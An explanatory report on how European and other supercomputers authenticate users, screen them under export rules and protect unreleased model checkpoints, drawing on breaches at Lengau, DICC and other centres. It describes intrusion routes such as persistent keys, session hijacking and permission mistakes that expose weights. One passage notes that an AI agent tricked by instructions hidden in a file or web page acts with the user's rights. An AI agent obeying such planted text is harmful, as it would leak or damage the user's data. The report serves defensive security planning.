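Attackers can also get at users' passwords through the systems around a supercomputer. In November 2023 an attacker put ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, on the server that hosted the user pages of DICC, the computing centre at Malaysia's Universiti Malaya. The cluster seemed unaffected, but the centre told anyone who had recently tried to log in to those pages to change their password immediately (DICC, 2023).

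### South Africa

Lengau, South Africa's flagship supercomputer, belongs to the Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC), part of the state research council, the CSIR. On 25 May 2026 its users noticed that it had become slow. The CHPC shut down the nodes, restored each one's software from a clean copy and let the users back in, according to MyBroadband's *South Africa's flagship supercomputer hacked* (2026). Another attack followed on 30 May, and the CHPC disconnected the machine from the internet.

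The CHPC has not explained how the second attack succeeded against a freshly installed system. Reinstalling a node does not change the files in users' directories, which are on the shared file system, or invalidate keys and passwords that an intruder has already copied. An intruder could use either to return within days, or could exploit the original flaw again if the reinstalled system still contained it.

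The attackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency. MyBroadband used an online calculator to estimate that Lengau's processors could earn thousands of rand a day in Monero, probably a few hundred US dollars. Lengau's nine GPU nodes would add only 51 rand.

The damage went beyond mining. On 30 May the CHPC told its users that the attackers had probably compromised usernames, passwords, private keys and data on the file system. The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA's supercomputer offline* reported that the CSIR also confirmed the breach had affected credentials. But the CSIR told MyBroadband after publication that there was no evidence that users' research data had been compromised. These statements are compatible, since the CHPC was describing what the attackers could reach and the CSIR was describing what investigators had found. Anyone with an unreleased model on Lengau should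 still have acted on the CHPC's warning.

On 2 June the CHPC expected the outage to last until at least 8 June. w.media's *Crypto-mining attack hits Lengau supercomputer as South Africa readies upgrade* (2026) reports that Blade Nzimande, the science minister, told Parliament in August that the attackers had exploited weaknesses in a ten-year-old system with parts that their manufacturers no longer fully supported. The CSIR's defence and security specialists were doing the forensic work. A replacement four times as fast is due to start in phases, the first by the end of November 2026 and the last by March 2027. Lengau is probably running again, since w.media mentions continuing research on it, but it is not clear when it came back.

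No published evidence links the Singapore and South African break-ins to Copy Fail, though both came within four weeks of its disclosure. Singapore's NSCC had just closed its machines to deal with a flaw of the same type. South Africa's Lengau dates from 2016, and if it still had its original kernel, Copy Fail would not have worked on it.

### What centres publish

Neither NSCC nor the CHPC has named the flaw or the stolen account that let the attackers in. Tan refused to release Singapore's investigation reports because they could help malicious actors, and said that the country had applied the lessons across its own research infrastructure. The concern is reasonable while other machines still have the same weakness, but the administrators of those machines most need the details. Lengau's users noticed trouble three days after the attack in Singapore. NSCC may have warned other centres privately.

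Bath is unusual in that outsiders can read an hour-by-hour account of the incident, though it took six years to appear. According to it, the deputy director of IT approved a draft message about the incident on the morning of 14 May 2020 that omitted SSH keys, although staff at Isambard had named keys as the likely means of spread the night before. Davenport's long-term lessons include a national rethink of emergency communications.

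Publicly known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Lengau's users noticed the attack because mining slowed the machine down, and the Tianjin breach became public because someone wanted to sell the files. Spies have no reason to mine or to sell what they copy. The closest known example of a quiet intruder is the group behind Kobalos, the password-stealing backdoor that ESET described in 2021. Someone who used a stolen key to copy one 140 GB file, ran no jobs and offered nothing for sale would be even harder to detect.

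## How do users get accounts and log in?

Each centre sets its own login rules, and they differ a lot. The SSH credentials that CSCS issues for Alps expire after a day. On LUMI, many users still log in with ordinary SSH keys, the kind that intruders stole in 2020, although new EuroHPC projects have used expiring credentials since April 2026.

### From invitation to login node

Researchers cannot sign up for a LUMI account on their own, even if their group has won time on the machine through a scheme such as Belgium's national competition. According to LUMI's instructions for new users, a resource allocator (the body that hands out one funder's share of the machine) must create a project in a web portal and invite its members by email.

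Belgium's portal runs on Puhuri, a system that the Nordic countries developed to manage users and projects on several supercomputers. The researcher logs in through MyAccessID, a login service from GÉANT, the organisation that manages Europe's research network. In MyAccessID, the researcher selects the University of Antwerp and enters their university username and password. The university confirms the researcher's identity to MyAccessID, which passes the confirmation on to the portal. The researcher then accepts LUMI's terms of use, which require an institutional email address. According to *Getting Access to LUMI*, people have to log in the same way every time, because MyAccessID treats anyone using different credentials as a new person, whom Puhuri does not recognise.

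The researcher then creates a pair of SSH keys and pastes the public one into their MyAccessID profile, as described in LUMI's *SSH authentication*. MyAccessID sends a copy to LUMI, which can take a couple of hours, and the researcher receives their new username by email. They can then connect from a terminal to lumi.csc.fi, which assigns them more or less at random to one of the four login nodes. LUMI does not accept passwords from a terminal. It also has a web interface, where users log in through their institution and can reach their files or open a remote desktop without an SSH key.

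The university plays no part in SSH logins after the first day. LUMI checks only that the connecting computer has the private key. If the researcher leaves Antwerp a month later, these steps would not stop the key from working. LUMI closes accounts that no longer belong to a project or have been inactive for several months, so the researcher could keep access long after leaving the job.

### Many allocators, one machine

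LUMI's 12 funders, EuroHPC and the 11 consortium countries, invite users through 11 different portals. Belgium, Iceland and the Netherlands share one, while Poland, Sweden and Estonia each have their own. Finnish projects go through MyCSC, the portal of the hosting centre, CSC, and their users register their keys there instead of in MyAccessID. CSC is the allocator only for Finland and EuroHPC, so the other ten countries admit users to a machine that CSC runs.

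All these users share the same login nodes and storage, so if one allocator checks its applicants carelessly, the other funders' projects are also at risk. The arrangement also makes it harder to tell who is behind each account. Some people have two accounts on LUMI, which *Getting Access to LUMI* calls an unfortunate consequence of early decisions about project management. CSC recently began letting people link their MyCSC and MyAccessID identities to avoid these duplicates. A few projects also have "robot accounts", which do a fixed job such as importing data and belong to no particular person.

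### Who vouches for the user?

LUMI's staff never meet most of its users, so they rely on identity federation, in which one organisation accepts another's verification of a user's identity. eduGAIN, the academic network behind this system, connects over 6,000 identity providers, mostly universities, with more than 27 million users, according to GÉANT.

Those institutions do not all pass on the same information. eduGAIN sets no minimum, and according to MyAccessID's information for service providers, many British universities send only a meaningless identifier or nothing consistent. MyAccessID therefore checks that each profile contains a usable set of details. This check does not show how carefully the university verified the person's identity.

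LUMI asked institutions to state formally how well they had verified each user's identity, as a "level of assurance". Slides from GÉANT (2023) show that the 1 March deadline was moved to later in the year after users reacted to warning messages, and that adoption was about 15%. GÉANT started work on an alternative, in which MyAccessID would check users' identities itself.

By 2026, IT4Innovations, the Czech centre that hosts the Karolina supercomputer, was telling people who joined through EuroHPC's new platform that they must verify their identity with a passport (IT4Innovations' *EFP Account*). But in June GÉANT still described identity verification and multi-factor authentication in MyAccessID as pilots. According to a May draft of LUMI's access guide, not yet approved for release, passport checks were unavailable for projects managed through Puhuri, which include all the national ones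 except Finland's. Passport checks therefore seem to be running for new EuroHPC users but not for most others.

A passport check makes it harder to obtain an account under a false name, but it doesn't stop an intruder from stealing the account of someone who passed the check.

### Why a long-lived key is weak

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which had two clusters offline in May 2020, describes the problems with SSH keys to its users in NHR@KIT's *SSH Keys*. A centre cannot check a key's passphrase. Keys also have no expiry date, so people often use the same pair for years and lose track of which systems accept it. Users could limit a key to certain commands or internet addresses, but most don't.

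Centres can only ask users to be careful with their SSH keys. LUMI tells them never to leave the passphrase empty and to keep the private key on their own computer. But an appendix for MareNostrum 5 users, *SSH Public Key Authentication*, leaves the passphrase empty "for convenience", so that users can log in without typing anything. The June 2025 version of LRZ's *ssh* strongly discourages keys because they get stolen, and recommends passwords for most users.

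On an ordinary Linux machine, a file called authorized_keys in the user's home directory lists the public keys accepted for login. The user can edit this file, so an intruder who gets into the account can add their own key and log in again even after the owner changes the password and replaces the stolen key.

KIT's clusters ignore authorized_keys files, so adding a key to one doesn't give access. Users have to register their SSH keys in a central system, which rejects any key that was registered before and revokes each one after six months.

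### One-time codes and one-hour keys

KIT also requires a second factor for every login, normally a six-digit code from a phone app or a small hardware device. The server and the device each calculate the code from a shared secret and the current time, so they don't need to contact each other, as Jülich explains in Jupyter-JSC's *2 Factor Authentication*. The codes change every 30 seconds, and at KIT each works only once. A doctored SSH program like those of 2020 could still record the password and the code, but the thief could not use them to log in later.

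Typing a code for every connection is tedious for people who connect dozens of times a day, so KIT lets users connect with a registered key for one hour after they log in with a password and a code. A stolen key doesn't work unless its owner has logged in this way within the past hour. Users with a hardware security key, a small device that they touch to approve a login, do not need the codes.

Automatic jobs are harder to authenticate because a script cannot confirm a login on a phone. For these jobs KIT issues "command keys", which it calls "high-value targets" because they always work. Each key can run only one command, from one address or a small group of addresses. An administrator has to approve it, and it expires after a month. Long training runs are likely to need something similar, because people cannot start every transfer of data or checkpoints by hand.

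KIT is unusually strict about where users connect from. Its machines accept connections only from a list of mostly German research networks, according to NHR@KIT's *Login*. Anyone else has to use a university's VPN or ask KIT to add their address. This would block an intruder who connected directly from abroad with a stolen key. However, the 2020 intruders had already broken into a computer at a university in Kraków, and could have looked for another to break into on a listed network. Such a list would be hard to maintain for LUMI, which has users across 11 countries and beyond.

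### Certificates

SSH is older than university web logins and accepts only a few kinds of proof of identity, most commonly keys (Gudu, Hardt and colleagues, 2025, *Enabling Secure Shell Access with OpenID Connect*). Certificates connect SSH to web logins. The user logs in on a web page, usually with a second factor. A certificate authority, a server that the centre trusts, then signs the user's public key together with a username and an expiry time. The login node checks the signature and the expiry time. It needs only the authority's public key to do this, so nobody has to keep lists of users' keys on every machine.

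According to a July 2026 version of CSCS's *Using SSH*, users of Alps cannot log in over SSH with a password. After they pass multi-factor authentication, CSCS signs their SSH key, and the signature lasts one day by default. Users can have at most five keys signed a day. If they think someone has copied a key, they can revoke it, and all of CSCS's systems reject it immediately. CSCS is phasing out an older option to generate the whole key pair on its server, because the private key then has to travel over the internet.

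Users reach the Alps clusters through a computer called Ela, which serves only as a relay. CSCS describes two ways to connect, and the second is less safe. In the first, Ela forwards encrypted traffic, and the user's laptop proves its identity directly to the cluster. In the second, the user logs in to Ela and lets it pass requests for proof of identity back to the laptop. An intruder with root access on Ela could then send such requests too and log in to the clusters as that user for as long as the user stayed connected.

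Other centres also require short-lived certificates. Leonardo in Italy requires two-factor authentication and a certificate that lasts 12 hours (Cineca's *Access to the Systems*). CSC requires 24-hour certificates on Roihu, its new national supercomputer (CSC's *SSH client on macOS and Linux*). CSC also hosts LUMI, where the rule for most users is less strict.

According to the consultancy StackHPC, the Bristol centre that runs Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer built its own certificate authority for users from other institutions, to avoid collecting and later withdrawing their keys by hand. Each certificate lasts 12 hours, after which users must authenticate again. This kind of design is often called "zero trust", meaning that the system regularly rechecks users instead of trusting them because they got in once or come from a familiar network. Isambard users have a separate account for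 each project, whereas LUMI normally gives each person one account for all of their projects.

How much would this have helped in 2020? The intruders collected keys on one machine and tried them on others, and the first hacks may have come months before the shutdowns. Certificates would have made that collection worthless within a day. They help much less against a thief who already knows which file to take. The certificate sits on the laptop next to the private key, so anyone who copies one can copy both. A one-day certificate stolen at a random moment has 12 hours left on average, and copying the weights of a 70B model in that time takes

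140 GB ÷ 43,200 seconds ≈ 3.2 MB per second,

which many home connections can manage. SSH also checks a certificate only when a connection opens, so a session can continue after its certificate has expired. Isambard closes sessions after 24 hours without any input, mainly to limit problems with long-running ones.

### The EuroHPC Federation Platform

Until 2026, a project with time on several European machines had to register its members separately at each one. Staff transferred accepted projects to each system by hand, and users needed a different portal and credentials for each, according to *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (EFP)* (Lanzanova, 2026). Under this arrangement, OpenEuroLLM, with time on four machines, has four sets of credentials to protect.

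The EuroHPC Federation Platform is meant to replace separate registrations with a single one. A consortium led by CSC began developing it in January 2025, and the first release came on 15 April 2026 (EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform to streamline access* (2026)). Users log in through MyAccessID, and the platform passes their projects on to the machines automatically.

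In *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (and link with EOSC AAI)*, Öster (2025) promised that the platform would check users' identities with a biometric passport or a national electronic ID, and require multi-factor authentication for everything, including issuing SSH credentials. If a user's university does not offer a second factor, the platform would supply one. It would also admit company staff, who have no university to vouch for them.

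According to a July 2025 description by GÉANT, a user logging in from a terminal approves the request in a browser with both authentication factors. The terminal program then receives a token tied to the user and sends it to the certificate authority, which checks the token and the user's rights and returns a short-lived certificate.

The certificate authority is now the most sensitive part of the system, because anyone who controlled its signing key could issue valid certificates for any user. The Danish organisations DeiC and WAYF wrote its software, and DeiC keeps the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. WAYF reports that the German company Hackmanit reviewed the software's security favourably.

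Only some EuroHPC systems use the platform so far. LUMI was among the first, and IT4Innovations and IZUM, which hosts Slovenia's Vega, also direct users to it. On Sweden's new machine, Arrhenius, EuroHPC users log in with the platform's certificates, while everyone else uses a password and a one-time code (NAISS's *How to login using the terminal*). EuroHPC is starting with new projects and plans to connect all of its systems between 2027 and 2029.

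Ordinary keys still work alongside the new certificates. On LUMI, only projects managed through the platform use certificates, and LUMI tells all other users to register ordinary keys. Those users include members of EuroHPC projects that began before 15 April 2026. These projects will eventually end, but projects from the consortium countries, which control half of LUMI's computing time, also use ordinary keys. An intruder looking for a reusable key can therefore target the users without certificates.

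The platform also connects machines that used to be separate, and its web interface provides a command line and file management for all of them. Someone who took over a model developer's login could therefore reach the project's files on several supercomputers at once. In 2020, a stolen key worked only on machines to which its owner had copied the matching public key. On balance the change still looks like an improvement, because the new login is harder to steal and expires quickly, and administrators have one identity to block instead of four.

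### The rules compared

"None mentioned" in the table means that the centre's login instructions contain no such rule. Jülich's row is incomplete and Japan's ABCI 3.0 is missing because their current SSH rules are unconfirmed. Since November 2018, Jülich's users have opened an account on a portal called JuDoor and then applied to join a project, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Get an account*. In 2024, they could request a second login factor for Jülich's browser-based service. The entry for MareNostrum 5 comes from BSC's *MareNostrum 5*, which predates the federation platform.

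| Machine and users | Who vouches for the user | Second factor for SSH | Does the credential expire? | Limits on source address | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI, national and older EuroHPC projects | Mostly the home institution | None mentioned | No expiry mentioned | None mentioned | LUMI, autumn 2026 |
| LUMI, EuroHPC projects since April 2026 | Home institution, with passport or electronic ID | Yes, by design | Yes, short-lived certificate | None mentioned | LUMI, autumn 2026; Öster, December 2025 |
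| MareNostrum 5 | BSC, at the project manager's request | None mentioned | Only the first password | None for the public login nodes | BSC, November 2025 |
| JUPITER and JUWELS | Jülich, through JuDoor | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Forschungszentrum Jülich, rules of November 2018 |
| Alps | CSCS | Yes, to have a key signed | After one day by default | None mentioned, but all users pass through Ela | CSCS, July 2026 |
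| KIT's HoreKa 2 | Home institution | Yes, renewed hourly for keys | Keys after six months | Listed networks only | NHR@KIT, autumn 2026 |

MareNostrum 5 seems to have the weakest login in the table. As of November 2025, users connected with a username and a password, which they had to change only once. BSC blocks outgoing connections from the cluster, so an intruder could not use it to reach other centres directly. But anyone with the password could log in from their own computer and download files.

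### What a strict login does not stop

All these methods check the user when a connection opens. Malicious software on a model developer's laptop can wait until the developer has logged in and then send its own commands through the open connection. A command to copy a checkpoint would then come from the right account and the usual address, after the right second factor. At KIT, the software could also open new connections during the hour in which the key works. A hardware security key would prevent that, since the owner has to touch it, but it would not protect a connection that was already open.

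KIT warns users not to install the app that generates one-time codes on the computer they use to log in. An attacker who takes over a computer with the app on it gets both the password and the codes, and no longer has to wait for the owner to connect.

AI agents are a newer security risk because an agent working in a user's account can normally do whatever that user can do. If someone tricks the agent with instructions hidden in a file or web page, the login system won't stop it, because the user has already logged in. KIT forbids users to run agents such as ChatGPT or Claude interactively on its login nodes, but it does so because they were overloading those nodes, and it sends users to compute nodes instead.

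Thieves can also trick users into logging them in. When a login started in a terminal has to be approved in a browser, the user must judge whether they started it. A convincing message could lead a researcher to approve a login that a thief had started, and the certificate would go to the thief's computer.

A weak point of federated login is the user's university account. For LUMI's national projects, the user's public key is stored in their MyAccessID profile, which they can open with their university login. Someone who steals the university password could therefore register a new key in the profile and wait a couple of hours for it to reach LUMI, without needing the passphrase on the real key. A university that requires a second factor would make this much harder, but LUMI's instructions for those projects do not mention one.

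## Who is allowed to use the machines?

A university can confirm a person's identity, but that does not settle whether they may use a supercomputer. LUMI decides mainly by where people work, where they log in from and what they want to compute. GWDG, in Göttingen, also records its users' citizenship and restricts people from embargoed countries. Both centres cite the same EU regulation.

### Nationality, residence, employer and purpose

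An access rule can depend on a user's nationality, the country where they live or currently are, their employer, or the purpose of their project. The first three are easy to treat as one when they all point to the same country, as they do for an Iranian physicist at a university in Tehran. But an Iranian doctoral student in Antwerp who is helping to train a Dutch-language model has a Belgian address and employer and a civilian project, so a rule based on nationality could give a different result from one based on residence or employer.

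Centres sometimes confuse the tests. GWDG's *Export Control* applies the restrictions by "country of origin" in one place and by "home country" in another, while the user portal records citizenship. Whether a German citizen born in Tehran is restricted would depend on which of these is used.

The rules exist because supercomputers are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 controls the export of listed dual-use goods, software and technical knowledge from the EU. Someone abroad can log in to a European supercomputer and use it without anything being shipped, so centres treat remote access as a possible export.

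The student in Antwerp is a harder case, because nothing leaves the EU. The regulation covers technical assistance given inside the EU only when the recipient lives outside the EU and is there temporarily, and the help might serve weapons or certain military uses. Heidelberg University's *Foreign trade law requirements for the use of cloud services* describes the scope more broadly, as support for people "in or from third countries" through supercomputers. The words "or from" could cover a foreign student who has lived in Germany for years. Heidelberg adds that exchanging basic research or information that is already public is not critical.

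American law depends more directly on citizenship. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to the country of the foreigner's latest citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule matters in Europe because the machines contain American chips, and the suppliers pass on American restrictions in their contracts. But running a program on a GPU does not normally reveal the technology for making one.

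### EuroHPC's rules

EuroHPC controls up to half the computing time on its largest machines. Its 2021 founding regulation, published on EUR-Lex, opens that share to users "residing, established or located" in an EU member state or an associated country, meaning a non-EU country that has joined the relevant EU funding programme. That programme is Horizon 2020 for the oldest machines and Horizon Europe or Digital Europe for those acquired after 2020. The regulation contains no nationality test, so the Antwerp student qualifies.

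Organisations elsewhere need approval from EuroHPC's Governing Board, which can admit them in "duly justified cases" if this is in the EU's interests. The board consists of the European Commission, 36 participating states and three private members, according to *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025).

Britain is an example of how association works in practice. Under the agreement on leaving the EU, British applicants stayed eligible to use machines funded by Horizon 2020 (EuroHPC JU, *Access to EuroHPC Systems*). Britain joined EuroHPC in May 2024, but the UK government (2024) warned that a few projects remained limited to EU member states.

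The regulation also requires that the machines be used mainly for civilian applications, although the EU can request direct access for cases it considers essential to its security and defence. Most projects outside industry must follow open-science rules.

These conditions cover EuroHPC's share of MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER as well as LUMI. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call* describes a single 2026 competition for very large projects, which offers time on all three machines and on Leonardo. It is unconfirmed whether BSC applies its own nationality test on MareNostrum 5.

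### LUMI's export and sanctions terms

In the export terms it approved on 10 February 2026, LUMI (2026) classifies both its hardware and its computing service as dual-use, and warns that users' results and expertise can be dual-use too. Users confirm that they are not on a sanctions list, have no commitments that would break export law, and do not use LUMI in countries under sanctions. They must not send software, results, data or "competences" to countries under export restrictions or sanctions.

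The condition on employers is broad. Users must have no affiliation with organisations "operating in countries subject to sanctions". Read literally, this could exclude someone whose employer has one office in such a country, and the terms do not specify how severe the sanctions must be. The Swedish allocator, NAISS (2026), counts some 40 EU sanctions regimes, many of which target particular people or organisations. Its own rule is narrower, covering affiliation with organisations that are themselves under sanctions or export restrictions.

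The project manager is responsible for most of the checking and must ensure that no member is on a sanctions list. LUMI's general terms of the same date (LUMI, 2026) also make the project's lead researcher responsible for having each member's identity vetted. Sanctions lists contain names, so a lead researcher can search them without asking about anyone's passport. Users and allocators must tell LUMI about suspected breaches. LUMI must inform the export control unit of Finland's foreign ministry if it suspects that a project is breaking export rules, and the police if it suspects a crime.

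LUMI warns that hardware and software makers may still limit use by nationality or affiliation, and promises to show users any such terms. The licence for Ansys, an engineering simulation program, excludes sanctioned people, according to a slide from *Exportkontrolle und HPC*, a 2024 talk at FAU, the university in Erlangen.

Location restrictions are easier to enforce automatically. CSC, which hosts LUMI, has strengthened its network monitoring to block access to its computing infrastructure from sanctioned countries. NAISS allows access only from the EU and about ten other countries, including Japan, the United States and Britain, and forbids users to get around this with a VPN. This rule excludes a user in China but not a Chinese citizen in Stockholm. NAISS says its restrictions are typically based on a user's actions, affiliation and location "rather than citizenship".

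These terms are hard to apply to open models. LUMI requires research results to be public unless it has agreed otherwise, but it also forbids users to transfer results to countries under restrictions. Anyone can download a published model, including people in Russia. Heidelberg's exception for public information suggests that published weights are usually not a problem, but the exception does not cover unreleased checkpoints. NAISS lists model weights among the items users must not transfer, and warns that putting files on cloud storage or in a shared repository may count as a transfer.

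### Following the student

Suppose the Antwerp project has won time on LUMI through Belgium's national competition. Belgium checks the student's citizenship when it issues a visa, and the university may check it again when it hires the student. The student then joins LUMI through the invitation and university login described earlier. The Belgian allocator records the project's purpose and the lead researcher checks the sanctions lists, but LUMI's published procedure doesn't include a citizenship check.

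If the project instead came through EuroHPC's new platform, the student would show a passport or an electronic ID. The stated purpose is to prove identity, and LUMI's export terms apply the same way whatever nationality the document shows.

The student could still lose access. An honorary post at a university in Tehran would conflict with the rule on affiliation, and logging in during a family visit there would break the rule on location. CSC's monitoring might detect that login, but a VPN could hide where it came from.

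In Göttingen, the student's citizenship would affect access from the start. Users select their home country in the project portal, and lead researchers classify each project as civil, dual-use or military. If the country is under embargo, GWDG admits the student to a civil project with limited computing time. For a dual-use project, it blocks the student until the lead researcher provides consent from BAFA, Germany's export control office. It does not admit the student to military projects.

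GWDG's rule is stricter for lead researchers. If a lead researcher's home country is under embargo, the restrictions cover the whole project, and even civil work needs consent from BAFA, the German export control office, to get a larger computing quota. An Iranian professor in Göttingen would probably need that consent to train a language model, because training takes a great deal of computing time.

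Other German centres rely on signed declarations. Under LRZ's *Export Control Regulations End User*, users affirm either that they are not citizens of a country under an arms embargo or that their results have no link to military use. The student could gain access by affirming the second statement. Ruhr University Bochum's *Compliance Export Control Regulations* is stricter, since applicants declare that no project member is a citizen of a restricted country unless BAFA has issued a permit. RWTH Aachen warns that citizens of some countries may need BAFA's authorisation, and makes the lead researcher of a computing project responsible for this.

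Jülich's published rules concern affiliation. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Apply for computing time* requires the lead researcher in its main national competitions to belong to a German university or research institution. New members of a project on DEEP, one of Jülich's smaller systems, must be accepted by the project's leader and sign a usage agreement, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Join a project on the DEEP system*. It is unconfirmed whether JUPITER's usage agreement includes a citizenship question. A declaration like LRZ's is likely, because Jülich works under the same German law.

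CSCS's *User Regulations* for Alps contain no nationality or sanctions clause. CSCS grants access to individuals, for the purposes stated in the project application, and investigates suspicious runs. Users must also follow a general ETH Zurich policy on computer use, and Swiss export law applies whether or not the regulations mention it.

### Japan's rule on foreign influence

ABCI belongs to AIST, a Japanese public research institute, and is subject to the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The act requires a licence to give controlled technology to a non-resident, even inside Japan. Foreigners generally become residents after six months in the country, or as soon as they start work at an office there. A foreign doctoral student who had been in Japan for a year therefore used to count as a resident, whatever their nationality.

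In May 2022 Japan's economy ministry closed part of this gap. It now treats residents as non-residents for this purpose if they are under strong foreign influence. This covers people who work under a contract with a foreign government or company and are subject to its direction, people who receive at least a quarter of their annual income from a foreign government, and people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions. Japanese citizens can fall into any of these groups.

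If the Antwerp student moved to Tokyo on a scholarship from the Iranian government, the second group would probably apply. The same student on a Japanese salary, with no other ties, would count as a resident. Organisations usually check this by asking people to sign a declaration. The rule covers only controlled technology, which an ordinary language-model project may not involve. What ABCI asks of each new user is unconfirmed.

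The table sets out the tests. "None mentioned" means that the published rules contain no such test.

| Rules | Nationality | Where the user lives or is | Employer or other ties | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC's share of LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER | None mentioned | EU or associated country | Organisation in the EU or an associated country | Focus on civilian use |
| LUMI, all users | Only if a supplier requires it | Not in a country under sanctions | No organisation operating in such a country | Fixed before the account opens |
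| Jülich, main national competitions | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Lead researcher at a German institution | Must belong to an active project |
| Alps | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | As stated in the application |
| Japanese export law, including ABCI | None | Licence needed for non-residents | Foreign employers, funding or instructions | Applies to controlled technology |
| GWDG, Göttingen | Yes | Restricted in embargoed countries | None mentioned | Civil, dual-use or military |

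### Should centres screen by nationality?

The German centres that ask about citizenship mostly cite the law as their reason. LRZ's *Compliance with German Export Control Regulations* says the centre must apply export rules whenever it grants access. Breaking these rules can be a serious crime, and Sweden's NAISS warns its users that they could face several years in prison.

There is also a security argument for refusing applicants from the most hostile countries. Someone with an ordinary account can try to become root through flaws such as Copy Fail, and a foreign intelligence service could get such an account without stealing anything by placing a student in a research group. Refusing these applicants removes the easiest way to do this, but the service could recruit someone with a different passport. Japan's test, which looks at who pays and instructs an applicant, addresses this risk more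 directly, though a spy can sign a false declaration.

The objection about discrimination has succeeded in court. The Netherlands had barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear-related courses and sites, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the state had not adequately justified singling out a whole nationality. That case concerned knowledge useful for nuclear weapons, where the argument for exclusion is about as strong as it can be, so excluding the same people from a project on Dutch grammar would be much harder to defend.

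Screening can also exclude people a project needs. The list of "critical citizenships" in the Erlangen talk includes China, Russia and Iran. In Göttingen, a researcher from an embargoed country can work on a civil project but only with limited computing time, which is a severe handicap in training a large model. No centre appears to have published how many applicants it has turned away, how many collaborations this ended, or whether it ever caught a hostile applicant.

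The clearest limit of screening is that it does not stop intruders who use stolen accounts. Checking the passports of the scientists whose accounts intruders used in May 2020 would not have kept them out. Blocking connections by location would not stop intruders who connect through a hacked computer inside the EU, as they did in 2020.

A team with an unreleased model can vet its own members without waiting for its centre to settle the argument. The lead researcher already decides who joins the project and can look closely at the ties and funding of a few dozen colleagues. Vetting the machine's thousands of other users is much harder, and it matters mainly if one of them can get past the permissions on the team's files.

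## Who can read a model checkpoint on the shared file system?

Everyone in the project that trained a model can normally read its checkpoints, as can the hosting centre's most trusted administrators and any intruder who gains root access. Other users of the machine can't, unless someone in the project loosens the permissions that block them.

### Owner, group and everyone else

Every file on a Linux machine has an owner and a group. It has separate permissions for the owner, members of the group, and everyone else with an account ("others" in Linux terms). A checkpoint's owner is usually the person whose job saved it, and its group is usually the project.

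To open a file, a user needs permission to pass through every directory above it. A directory closed to other users therefore protects everything inside it, even files whose own permissions let everyone read them.

People rarely set permissions by hand, so a new file usually keeps those it gets from the umask, a three-digit setting that removes rights from the owner, the group and everyone else, in that order. A 0 removes nothing, a 2 removes the right to change the file, and a 7 removes all rights. The table shows who can read or change a new checkpoint under common settings when its group is the project. The owner can do both in every case.

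| Umask | Project group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 002 | Can read and change | Can read |
| 022 | Can read | Can read |
| 007 | Can read and change | No access |
| 027 | Can read | No access |
| 077 | No access | No access |

The default umask matters because most users never change it. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, switched its default on one cluster from 022 to 077 because, according to its *File and Directory Access Control List (ACL)*, users had been unintentionally opening directories too widely.

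### How one change can expose the weights

Suppose a team keeps the weights of a 70B model on a machine with a umask of 022. The files are readable by everyone, but the centre has closed the project's top directory to outsiders. A developer tries to share a small test set with a colleague from another project, who gets a "permission denied" message, so the developer opens the top directory to everyone. Every account holder can now read both the test set and the 140 GB weights file, because the closed directory was the only thing protecting them.

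Copying the weights takes 140 seconds at 1 GB per second, which is slow for such a file system. The copy belongs to the user who made it, so that user keeps it even if the team closes the directory again an hour later. The team might never find out unless the administrators have set up the file system to record who opens which files.

Several centres prevent this mistake by controlling access to the top directory themselves. NCSA does not let users change the directory's access lists. Australia's national centre, NCI, forbids read access for others at that level, according to ACDGuide's *File permissions*. LUMI (2026) states in its technical and organisational measures of 24 June that users can restrict files inside a project further but cannot open them to people outside it.

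In its user documentation, LUMI is more cautious, warning that files opened to others may be accessible to all users, depending on where the files are. The two statements are compatible if the closed project directories protect the files inside them and some other locations don't. For example, everyone on a login node shares a directory for temporary files, so a developer who put a checkpoint there could expose it.

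MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, has gone further. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) explains that the laboratory's staff modified the Linux kernel so that ordinary users cannot give others any rights to their files, even on purpose. Users can share files only through approved project groups, each with a "data steward" who decides who joins. Support staff have a separate tool for publishing datasets and AI models that everyone should be able to read. This would have stopped the developer in the example, but it requires maintaining a modified kernel, which centres that already struggle to update their kernels may not want to do.

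### A student joins the project

Even when the permissions are exactly as the team intended, adding people to the project can expose the checkpoint. For example, a lead researcher who teaches a course might add 20 students to the model's project so they can use its GPU time for an exercise. On LUMI, project members can by default read everything in the project's directories, so any of these students could copy the whole 140 GB file.

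A student can copy the checkpoint into any other project they belong to, where that project's members can read it. When the course ends, the lead researcher removes the students from the course's project, but the copies remain. No security system would raise an alarm, since project members do these things every day.

If the group can also change files, a student could delete a checkpoint or replace it with an altered one. For its new machine, Roihu, CSC shows how to repair a folder whose files colleagues cannot open, with commands that let the whole project group read and change every file in the folder. This makes sense for collaborators, but it would also remove any restriction that one member had placed on a checkpoint there.

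A similar problem exists at NERSC, a large American centre with over 8,000 users. *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022) describes how permissions drift as members come and go, leaving teams unable to open their own files. NERSC built a tool that lets project leaders make an entire shared directory readable to the group. Permissions thus tend to be changed to allow more access, because people complain when they can't open a colleague's file but usually don't when too many people can.

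The safest arrangement is a separate project for the course, as LUMI does for its own training courses. A team could likewise keep its checkpoints in a second project with only the few people who need them, but it would have to ask the allocator for that project because computing time comes with it. Removing the group's access to the checkpoint directory is easier, but then only the owner can read the checkpoints, and nobody else can restart training from them if the owner is ill.

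### How often do people get this wrong?

There is very little evidence. The closest thing to a count is in *A distributed file system for a wide-area high performance computing infrastructure* (2010), a paper about TeraGrid, a former network of American research supercomputers. The paper examined the scratch directories of 1,964 users at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, where the umask was 077, and found that only one user had given the group permission to read and write.

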